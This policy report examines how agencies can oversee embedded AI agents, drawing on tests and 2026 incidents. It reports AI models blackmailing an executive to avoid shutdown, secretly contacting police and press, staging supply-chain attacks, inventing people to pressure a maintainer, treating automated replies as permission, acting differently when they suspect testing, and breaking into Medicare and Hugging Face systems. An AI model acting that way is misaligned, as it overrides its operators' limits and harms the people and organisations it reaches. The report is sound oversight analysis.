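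The arithmetic supports Rojas if "in the loop" means that someone approves every tool call, but not if it means that an officer approves a hundred serious ones. His alternative, continuous monitoring, also needs people, because someone has to read its reports and alerts. An agency that cannot spare an officer for 3.3 hours a day may struggle to investigate what its monitors find.

The military has not settled the question either. Lieutenant General Eubank's agents at Army Cyber Command still work with a human in the loop, and Michael said in November that the Pentagon needs "appropriate human judgment at every level". But in June, Insurance Journal (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the department's revised principles for choosing battle targets would allow AI to initiate action while humans monitor it, whereas humans now take the first step. Judgment "at every level" could describe both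 arrangements, but an officer who only monitors the AI cannot prevent an action just by withholding approval, and has to notice the problem and intervene in time.

### Whether a failure would slow adoption

Critics of the Pentagon's timetable reply that haste could be self-defeating. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption and the removal of old barriers, but they argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The Pentagon would then have met its 30-day target but gained very little. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June made assurance (work to keep AI reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars, but did not assign an office or direct money to it.

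A public failure, such as an agency's agent leaking a case file, could lead to laws that restrict AI more widely. Michael himself warned on 4 November that if Americans do not trust AI companies, "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He was arguing for a clear framework for the companies, but the same reasoning applies to agencies that use AI agents.

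The evidence from 2026 supports this reply less than its supporters might hope. In February, an American strike in Iran hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people, dozens of them children. Planners had used an AI targeting system, but the government has not released its investigation, so the public cannot tell whether the system contributed to the mistake. In June, Trump still told agencies in a memorandum to remove barriers to deployment. Political leaders committed to speed may press ahead even after a terrible failure. The operators Kane and Chaudhry have in mind can stop using a tool without announcing it, and a department that measures success by adoption rates would probably be slow to find out.

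## Whether models overstep in controlled tests

Whether restrictions are worth their drawbacks depends partly on how often an agent would overstep without them. Nobody seems to have published that rate for agents working in a government agency, so the evidence has to come from tests. In the relevant tests, researchers give a model a task, some tools and a situation, and record what it does, with no planted instructions and no outsider trying to take over the agent.

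### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic gave Claude control of the email account of a fictional company. As Graves recounts, the model learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. It wrote to Kyle, threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios for its study *Agentic Misalignment*, and most of them used blackmail in at least some runs. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other versions, models leaked confidential information to an outside company.

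The researchers threatened the model with replacement in some versions and gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction in others. Either pressure was enough for some models to misbehave, but nearly all behaved well when neither was present. An explicit instruction not to use personal matters as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it. The scenarios also left the model few harmless ways to achieve its goals, so the 96% blackmail rate is a poor estimate of how often an AI office assistant would threaten its manager.

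Later models did much better on this test. Graves reports that in May 2026 Anthropic put the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "near zero". Anthropic attributed the earlier behaviour to fiction in the training text. It also found that training a model on examples of correct conduct barely helped, but training it on the reasons for that conduct worked far better. However, a developer can train a model against a known scenario, so a low score on that scenario doesn't establish how the model will behave under unfamiliar pressure.

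### Reports to the police and the press

An investigations office might worry more about whistleblowing, which Pistillo and colleagues also list among the behaviours models have shown in research settings. They use the term for a model's attempts to report something covertly, without telling its developer or the organisation that uses it.

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line, and an instruction to take initiative or act boldly, it frequently locked the users out of systems or wrote to journalists and the police.

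"Frequently" doesn't give an exact rate, and the testers had combined most of the conditions likely to prompt a report. An anti-fraud office could create similar conditions unintentionally. Nearly every file contains apparent wrongdoing, the agent may have an email tool, and a manager who wants results might well tell it to show initiative. Leaving out that instruction would probably help. Removing outgoing email would help regardless of what the agent concluded about the building firm, provided it had no other way to contact outsiders.

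### What 122 runs of a hacking exercise produced

In July 2026, models showed a different fault in an exercise not designed to provoke it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could hack. Each agent had to get into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

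AISI counted an action as unsanctioned if it went beyond the scope of the exercise. It found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. They took place on the live internet and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

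The overall rate of about 8% describes none of the models well, as the breakdown shows.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. In the fraud office, one agent's bad idea could spread to others in a similar way if they shared a file of working notes.

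The agents' instructions were also less clear than the count suggests. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not say how the agents could use the internet. AISI had given them internet access to download tools. The agents therefore had broad access with no written rule about its use, much like a fraud agent whose account covers the whole bank database. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going out of scope.

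AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but that this is not the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to do the task properly. The flaws in the exercise make it more instructive for agencies, since officials also write incomplete instructions.

### How much one sentence changed

AISI recreated the behaviour in simulation to measure it safely. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in settings where internet access seemed to be on by accident. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the cyber classifiers off. Other AI models simulated the results of every tool call, so the agent could not reach any real system. Its instructions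 listed the networks it was allowed to attack, and the public internet was not among them.

GPT-6 Astra nevertheless tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did so, though it faced fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues count attempts, including those that the simulated maintainer blocked, although Help Net Security describes these runs as completed attacks.

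Some runs ended before the agent got that far, so the figures may be too low for these scenarios. They are probably too high for hacking exercises in general, because the researchers generated the scenarios using guidance about what tends to bring out the behaviour.

Their most useful result for an agency is that adding one sentence to the task instructions made the most serious kind of attempt much less common. On the ten scenarios that had led to the most overstepping by Astra in early testing, it made such an attempt in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). But an office can use that sentence only if it can list everything that is in scope. The fraud office can't list in advance everyone a case will involve, so it would have to rely on approval for each new person.

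An agent can also treat an automatic reply as approval. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The software always replied with a stock message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

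An agent that asks before acting is easier to supervise than one that doesn't, provided a person answers. Astra might do better than it did in the test if an officer read its request about the sister's accounts and refused it. But if the office's software answers every question with a stock encouraging reply to keep work moving, the agent may treat that reply as permission for the search.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its own tests of realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or excessive access. Security vendor Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as far better behaved while leaving out independent findings that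 undercut that claim. The system card does describe such findings.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, and AISI was looking for one narrow kind of misconduct, so both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI writes in the system card that its results highlight the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought. An agency choosing between the two models could not safely rely on either set of tests to rank them.

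### Giving the right answer and attacking anyway

One possible explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour is that it misunderstood its situation, since it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They took the most serious run at the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

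After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered the questions correctly, but even with all 16 it attacked in every observed run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the mismatch between what models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

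Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also produced more bad arguments than the other models did that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found favoured a simulated maintainer. They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for the conclusion that lets it continue.

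Asking an agent about the rules is therefore an easy but weak way to vet it. The fraud office could ask its agent whether it may open the records of a suspect's sister without a supervisor's approval. A correct answer would show that the agent can state the rule, but it would be much weaker evidence that the agent will follow the rule 150 tool calls into a stalled case.

### Finishing the task or protecting itself

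AISI concludes that the agents in its July exercise overstepped and used deception because they were trying to complete the task. Nobody had threatened to replace them, and none of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. In a separate post that month, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which fits the same pattern of models looking for any way to get a result.

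The model that blackmailed Kyle was trying to prevent its own shutdown. This motive can overlap with the motive to finish an assigned task, because Anthropic had also given its models goals, and a model that resists replacement may be protecting its chance to complete them. Agencies should still plan for the two motives differently. An embedded agent will seldom come across a plan to replace it, and an agency can keep such plans out of its reach. Difficult tasks, missing information and failed attempts, however, are part of ordinary casework.

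Overstepping to finish a task is also easy to mistake for diligence. If the sister's records revealed where the building firm's money had gone, the agent would deliver a better report, and a supervisor who read only the report might praise it. An agency that wants to discourage this should tell its agents that "I could not establish this within my authority" is an acceptable answer, and should accept it when they give it.

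An agent that overstepped to protect itself would be a more serious problem than one that overstepped to finish a task, because it might resist the office's attempts to correct it. Evidence of self-protection comes mainly from test scenarios in which researchers threatened the model. Overstepping to finish a task has now also been seen in an exercise whose organisers were measuring something else.

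### When a model suspects a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Models may also suspect a test without saying so. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. When Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the results suggested that both models suspected a test more often than their answers showed.

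It is hard to keep a capable agent from working out where it is running. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can skew the results in either direction. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct tends to behave better, so a good score may not predict how it behaves in real work. AISI thinks this may explain part of Opus 5.5's clean record. But a model that believes the people around it are simulated may treat an attack on them as harmless, so a bad score may exaggerate what it would do to real people. AISI could not rule this out for Astra, and it left Astra out of the follow-up on Mythos 5 because Astra suspected simulation too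 often for a reliable comparison.

Models also make these judgements badly. Astra declared a string of characters fake because it was 63 characters long, when it had 64. Within single runs, it described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. It made some of its attacks after describing the target as probably real.

The opposite mistake has already happened outside the laboratory. In the intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. A model's belief that it is in an exercise is therefore a weak excuse for misconduct in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An AI agent used by police might find training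 files with invented names alongside real files, and it should follow the same rules for both.

### From a test run to a working week

None of these rates can predict how often agents would overstep at an agency, because a run of a hacking exercise is very different from a session at work. A run may last hundreds of steps and contain several oversteps, while a session may be a single request to tidy up a memo. The 1.1 million sessions that the Pentagon had counted by mid-April had little in common with AISI's exercise, so it would be meaningless to apply AISI's 8% to them and conclude that about 90,000 included oversteps.

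A reassuring result can also mislead. Suppose the fraud office ran 500 realistic tests and saw no overstep. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (three divided by 500). If the agent handled 1,000 similar tasks a week, that would allow up to six oversteps a week. To lower that limit to less than one a week, the office would need several thousand tests with no overstep, and the tests would have to resemble the agent's actual work.

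Capability tests don't show whether a model would overstep its mandate. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardest simulated network, with the internet off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The result gives an agency some idea of the damage a model could do if it did overstep.

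The tests described here used a fictional company, hacking exercises, and simulated browsing and office tasks. None was set in police, investigative or intelligence work. Agencies may have run their own tests and kept the results secret. The AISI results suggest which conditions an agency should vary in its own test.

The fraud office could fill a copy of its database with invented people and give the agent a case in which the obvious leads end at the director's sister. In half the runs, the agent's instructions would include the rule that searching for a new person needs approval, and in the other half the rule would appear only in the office manual, which the agent could open. When the agent asked for approval, an officer would sometimes refuse and sometimes not reply. The office would count the unauthorised searches and the runs in which the agent stopped and reported that it could go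 no further. Human investigators could do the same exercise so that the office could compare their rate of unauthorised searches with the agent's.

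## What the incidents of 2026 show

Agents also overstepped on real systems in 2026. They reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare website, used several American government sites in unexpected ways, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and three other organisations. As far as anyone has established, these agents belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were training or testing them at the time. The incidents show what some agents did on live systems when a task became difficult, and how long people took to find out. They can't show how often agencies' own agents overstep, because none of these was an embedded agent using access that an agency had granted.

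### A question about skin medicines

The federal agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a public website for Medicare statistics. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The company sets such questions to train its models to find and interpret published information, according to its statement of 28 September, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

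The agent had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare website between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports this sequence, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

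The agent gained non-public access to the Medicare site. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and admits that its models used Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to".

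The task required only published statistics, so the agent exceeded its mandate as soon as it accessed systems behind the public site. Nobody had planted an instruction to do this or asked for secret data.

### Fifty-four days to find it and 29 to report it

OpenAI did not notice the Australian activity when it happened. Its staff found it in mid-August, during a review of earlier training and testing that began after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both July and mid-August as the date of discovery, but August is much better supported. OpenAI's statement gives mid-August, and the released documents imply the same, since they show that its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), reporting on a parliamentary hearing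 on 6 October, also gives August.

OpenAI told Services Australia by email on 10 September. The usual figure of 84 days, used in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. With Australian dates for both, the gap is 83 days. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had the incident on record, and another 29 before it sent the email. The second delay was shorter but is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the incident.

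Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that staff had considered the matter technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Kwon now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information. He is right, because an agency can take a vulnerable website offline while the developer is still working out what its agent did.

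The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox, which attracts hoaxes, once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and took the site offline that evening. They rated the impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the weakness nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

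OpenAI's first account was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI's statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relies on a developer's first account may therefore falsely reassure its minister.

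Services Australia was already checking OpenAI's account against its own logs, so it evidently had some record of the agent's visit but had not recognised it as an intrusion. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. A government inquiry will examine why Australian security agencies missed it, according to KSL's *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*.

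### Other Australian systems

OpenAI named three more Australian bodies in its statement and later added a fourth. According to OpenAI, none of these cases involved individual medical or criminal records. The cases differ in how clearly the agents overstepped.

- **New South Wales crime statistics:** An agent researching crime figures used a public mapping tool and received configuration details, operational logs and information about the website.
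- **Victorian health department:** Agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results.
- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** Agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to get past access controls, without success.
- **New South Wales parks service:** A model researching wildfires worked out details of a fire-history database that the service had not meant to expose, TechRadar reports.

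OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible, because that depends on the access policies of the agency running the system. The difference between permission and mandate applies here too, since the exposed key let the agents in but did not entitle them to use what they found. The same doubt would arise in the anti-fraud office if its agent came across a colleague's password in a case file and used it to finish a search.

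OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025 and may find more incidents. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors training runs as they happen and had warned New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but the new hack shows that the problem had not stopped.

### American government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. According to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, the sites were Census.gov and two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

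One agent used login credentials it had found online to get public Census Bureau data. Other agents shared public information from the SEC's website on an online forum. These details come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays New York Times reporting. The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said the information was publicly available and contained no private data. The SEC said it was not aware of any unauthorised access to non-public information. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to the SEC's data or systems.

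In the third case, Transluce, an outside laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found data on the open web about agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. The agents had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that the department's reviews found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". OpenAI was still investigating.

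Transluce also reported activity on other sites, including those of the Justice Department, the Navy and several states, but could not clearly link all of it to OpenAI. An agency that finds strange requests in its logs may likewise not know whom to contact. An embedded agent should be easier to trace, provided the logs record it under its own identity.

The delays in these cases cannot be calculated, because Hindustan Times places the activity in the summer and quotes OpenAI as saying only that it told the agencies "in recent weeks".

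### Intrusions during hacking tests

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July was more serious. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether agents could turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI says the agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to MyJoyOnline, they also used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. If that is right, the agents overstepped for much the same reason as in the Medicare case, even though the tasks had little in common.

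In the worst of these incidents, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it with powerful autonomous AI, and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI acknowledged nearly a week later that the agents were its own. Hugging Face could detect the agents more easily than Services Australia could, because trying thousands of methods at once is much more conspicuous than searching for one statistic.

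Senator Josh Hawley alleges that OpenAI kept testing after it detected rogue behaviour, and called that decision "reckless". Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he demanded records and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. If he is right, better detection alone would not have been enough, because somebody also needed to stop the test.

Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations during exercises in which it was supposed to hack a practice target. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. It found real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. It used only basic techniques and kept working towards its assigned goal, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*.

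Anthropic considers this less severe than the Hugging Face case, in which the agent escaped from its test environment. The company was judging its own conduct, but the distinction is reasonable because Claude had false information about where it was, while OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them. The distinction doesn't change the fact that an outsider's software had been in the three organisations' systems.

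### Were the incidents overstated?

Some coverage made the incidents sound worse than they were. TechRadar wrote that OpenAI's AI had "hacked national medical databases", but the Medicare site held statistics, which Albanese called non-sensitive. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed no personal information. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

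The American cases are even weaker evidence of danger. OpenAI said that none of them was a breach and that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, but it warned that a notice does not necessarily mean a security incident.

The number also looks small next to the amount of activity. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and testing runs, according to the released Australian documents. Even with only one billion runs, 100 notified organisations would be one for every ten million runs. This comparison is very rough, because the review is unfinished, many runs may have visited the same organisation, and some runs may have had no internet access. But it suggests that an agency could run thousands of ordinary tests and never see anything like the Medicare case.

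OpenAI and the affected agencies all had reasons to play the incidents down, and OpenAI's position on credentials changed within three weeks. Marles also called the Medicare case "really serious", which is a fair assessment. The agent was looking for an average, so it may not have been seeking patient records, but the harm stayed small mainly because the website held little sensitive information. One federal body had already blocked the agent, and it responded by trying another.

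The SEC case looks harmless largely because of whose agents were involved. If the fraud office's agent posted the building firm's public accounts on a forum, the post would disclose nothing secret but could alert the firm to the investigation. The same kind of post from an intelligence agency could reveal what the agency was interested in.

### What carries over to agencies' own agents

The Medicare case is the most relevant to agencies, even though the Hugging Face intrusion did more damage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests required agents to attack something, and the agents attacked the wrong targets, whereas the Medicare agent only had to look up a number. An official ranking tasks by risk would probably have put a question about skin medicines near the bottom, so agencies should also check tasks that sound harmless.

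**An agent may keep trying after it is refused access.** Suppose the fraud office has given its agent a narrow credential, and the database rejects a query about the director's sister. The agent might still try to trace the money by looking for her account details in a colleague's case notes or a shared spreadsheet. Anyone who sees only the error in the log may conclude that the control worked. AISI's hacking runs showed the same risk with agents that cannot finish a task by permitted means. An office could have its software pause the agent after a refused query and ask an officer whether the search should continue. It should also review what the agent did next, since the refused query itself did no harm.

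**Discovery can come too late to be useful.** OpenAI found the June intrusion in August because a different incident had prompted it to check. If the fraud office reviewed its agent's searches only after a scandal, prosecutors might already have used the sister's records. Reviewing past activity is also expensive at a developer's scale. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. An agency would have far less to read and could spread the work out by checking a sample every week.

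An agency is less likely to hear about a problem with its own agent than Services Australia was with OpenAI's, because the developer may not email to say that something went wrong. An embedded agent also does not have to break in. Its queries come from a valid account, so they may attract even less attention than the Medicare agent did. However, the agency holds the instructions, the case file and the log, so it does not have to wait 29 days for someone to share them.

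**Safeguards and internet access differ.** The Medicare agent was an experimental model without the full protections OpenAI puts on its public products. Agencies mostly buy released models, which should behave better, although some agencies ask suppliers to remove restrictions. An agent on a closed, classified network can't reach another government's website, but it can still reach the wrong records inside that network, and those may be much more sensitive than Medicare statistics.

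An agency can fix the notification problem without knowing how models behave. Its contract could require the supplier to contact a named security officer within a set number of hours of finding an incident, even if the facts are incomplete. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner", and both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Such a rule should also cover an agency whose agent enters another department's systems, because otherwise that department would depend on the agency's goodwill to be told.

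Public reporting is an incomplete record of agents overstepping. OpenAI had already emailed Services Australia when it published six reports on misbehaving models on 16 September, but the Medicare case was not among them. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". An agency whose own agent had overstepped would have at least as much reason to keep quiet, so silence from agencies is weak evidence that their agents have stayed within their limits.

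The table gives the delays as far as the dates allow.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Delay before discovery | Delay before the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics site | OpenAI | About 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | 29 more days until the email, then almost 36 hours until staff read it |
| New South Wales crime statistics, Victorian health department, Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | OpenAI | From June to mid-August | Until September |
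| Census Bureau and SEC | OpenAI | Unclear; the activity took place in the summer | Unclear; OpenAI gave notice in the weeks before 25 September |
| Education Department | Transluce | Unclear | Unclear; the department had checked its systems by 25 September |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Days at most within July; public by 16 July | Nearly a week more until OpenAI acknowledged its role |
| Three organisations that Claude entered | Unclear; Anthropic made the disclosure | Unclear | Unclear |

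## Checking an agent's actions against its authority

An agency's own agent should leave clearer traces than OpenAI's agent left at Services Australia, because it works through an account that the agency set up. To spot an overstep, reviewers need to know which agent made a query, on whose behalf, for which case and under what authority, but an ordinary access log records little of this.

### Whose name is in the log

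The easiest way to install an agent is to let it use the account of the person it works for. In the fraud office, the agent would act with the investigator's credentials, and the database would record every query under her name. If the agent opened the sister's bank records, the log would show that the investigator had opened them, and she would have trouble proving otherwise. An investigator who looked up her tenant by hand could also blame the agent. Sharing an account would also confuse the office's monitoring of its staff, because the investigator would appear to run two hundred searches in the middle of the night.

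The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give each agent its own identity, verified with its own cryptographic keys. Each agency would keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents running on its systems, and refuse access to any that aren't listed. That would be a big job at the Pentagon, given how many agents its staff have built. The keys also need protection, because someone who steals an agent's key can act under its name and the log will look legitimate.

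The agent's identity must also be tied to a person and a case. Each query by the fraud agent would then carry labels for the agent, the investigator and the building firm's case. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, that agent should carry the same labels. The six agencies recommend recording every such handover and giving it an expiry time. Otherwise a reviewer may trace the work from one agent to another without finding the person it was done for.

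### Which rules apply

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on agent identity but has not finished it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that proposes a NIST project on how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). NIST would test methods in its laboratories with commercial products and then publish a practical guide (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST scheduled a talk on its next steps for 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The draft is not binding, and the finished guide would be only advisory.

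Two memos from the White House budget office went further for civilian agencies. The first, from August 2021, listed the computer events agencies must log and required them to keep most of those logs searchable for a year and in storage for another 18 months. It covers technical events such as logins and network connections, so an agency could comply and still have no record of why an agent searched for someone. The second, from April 2025, required human oversight and continuing monitoring of "high-impact" AI, which includes many law enforcement uses, and gave agencies a year to comply. It might cover the fraud office's agent, but it excluded AI in national security systems, so it would not cover an agent on the Pentagon's secret networks.

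The joint guidance from the six cyber agencies covers logging in much more detail, but it too is only advice. The bills before Congress on agents' access and AI incidents had not become law by mid-November. None of these documents requires an intelligence agency to record the legal authority behind each of an agent's tool calls, although classified rules might. The closest public model is a set of rules for FBI staff who search foreign-intelligence data.

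### What an action log must hold

A useful log entry lets a reviewer judge a query without asking the agent. The table shows what the fraud office would need to record when its agent queries the sister's account.

| Field | Entry for this query | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Fraud agent 14, November version of the model | Whether other copies of this version did the same |
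| Person | The investigator | Whether she may see such records herself |
| Case | The building firm | Whether the case covers the sister |
| Legal authority | Power to pull records of people under documented suspicion | Whether anyone has documented a suspicion about her |
| Instruction | Check last year's invoices against the firm's payments | Whether the query served the task |
| Query | Five years of transactions on the sister's account | Whether the agent asked for more than it needed |
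| Data returned | 1,140 transactions | How much of her private life the office now holds |
| Outside contact | None | Whether any of the data left the office |

The legal authority field is the one most likely to be wrong. If the agent fills it in, the log holds only the agent's opinion of its own authority. The office's software should instead copy the authority from the case file, and leave the field blank if the file contains no suitable one.

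The software that carries out the tool calls should also write the log, and the agent should be unable to change it. The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete one. Their example of the risk is the patching agent that deleted firewall logs because an employee asked it to. The fraud office should also keep a copy outside its control, perhaps with an inspector general. Otherwise the head of the office could order a search of the petitioners' accounts and then have an administrator erase the evidence.

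Complete logs are large. According to the guidance, an agent's records can also be repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the important entries hard to find. A log that stored every result would be sensitive too, because it would duplicate the bank database, possibly with weaker protection. For records that don't change, the office could store a reference and a digital fingerprint, which it could use later to check whether anyone had altered the original. It would need full copies of web pages and other material that might disappear.

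### Following one query

With these fields in place, a program can compare each query with the case. For the query about the sister, the comparison would go like this:

1. The agent sends its query, labelled with its own identity, the investigator's name and the case number.
2. A separate checking program looks up the account number and finds that the account belongs to the director's sister.
3. The program opens the case record. It lists two subjects, the firm and its director, and a period of one year.
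4. The program finds three mismatches. The sister is not a subject, no supervisor has approved extending the case to her, and the query covers five years.
5. The program blocks the query and sends the mismatches to a supervisor, who can approve it, refuse it or ask the investigator for an explanation.

The office could instead let the query run and review it later that day. That would avoid delays, but by then the agent would have read the sister's records and might have used them. The joint guidance favours checking authority at the time of each request, which seems worth the occasional delay for private bank records.

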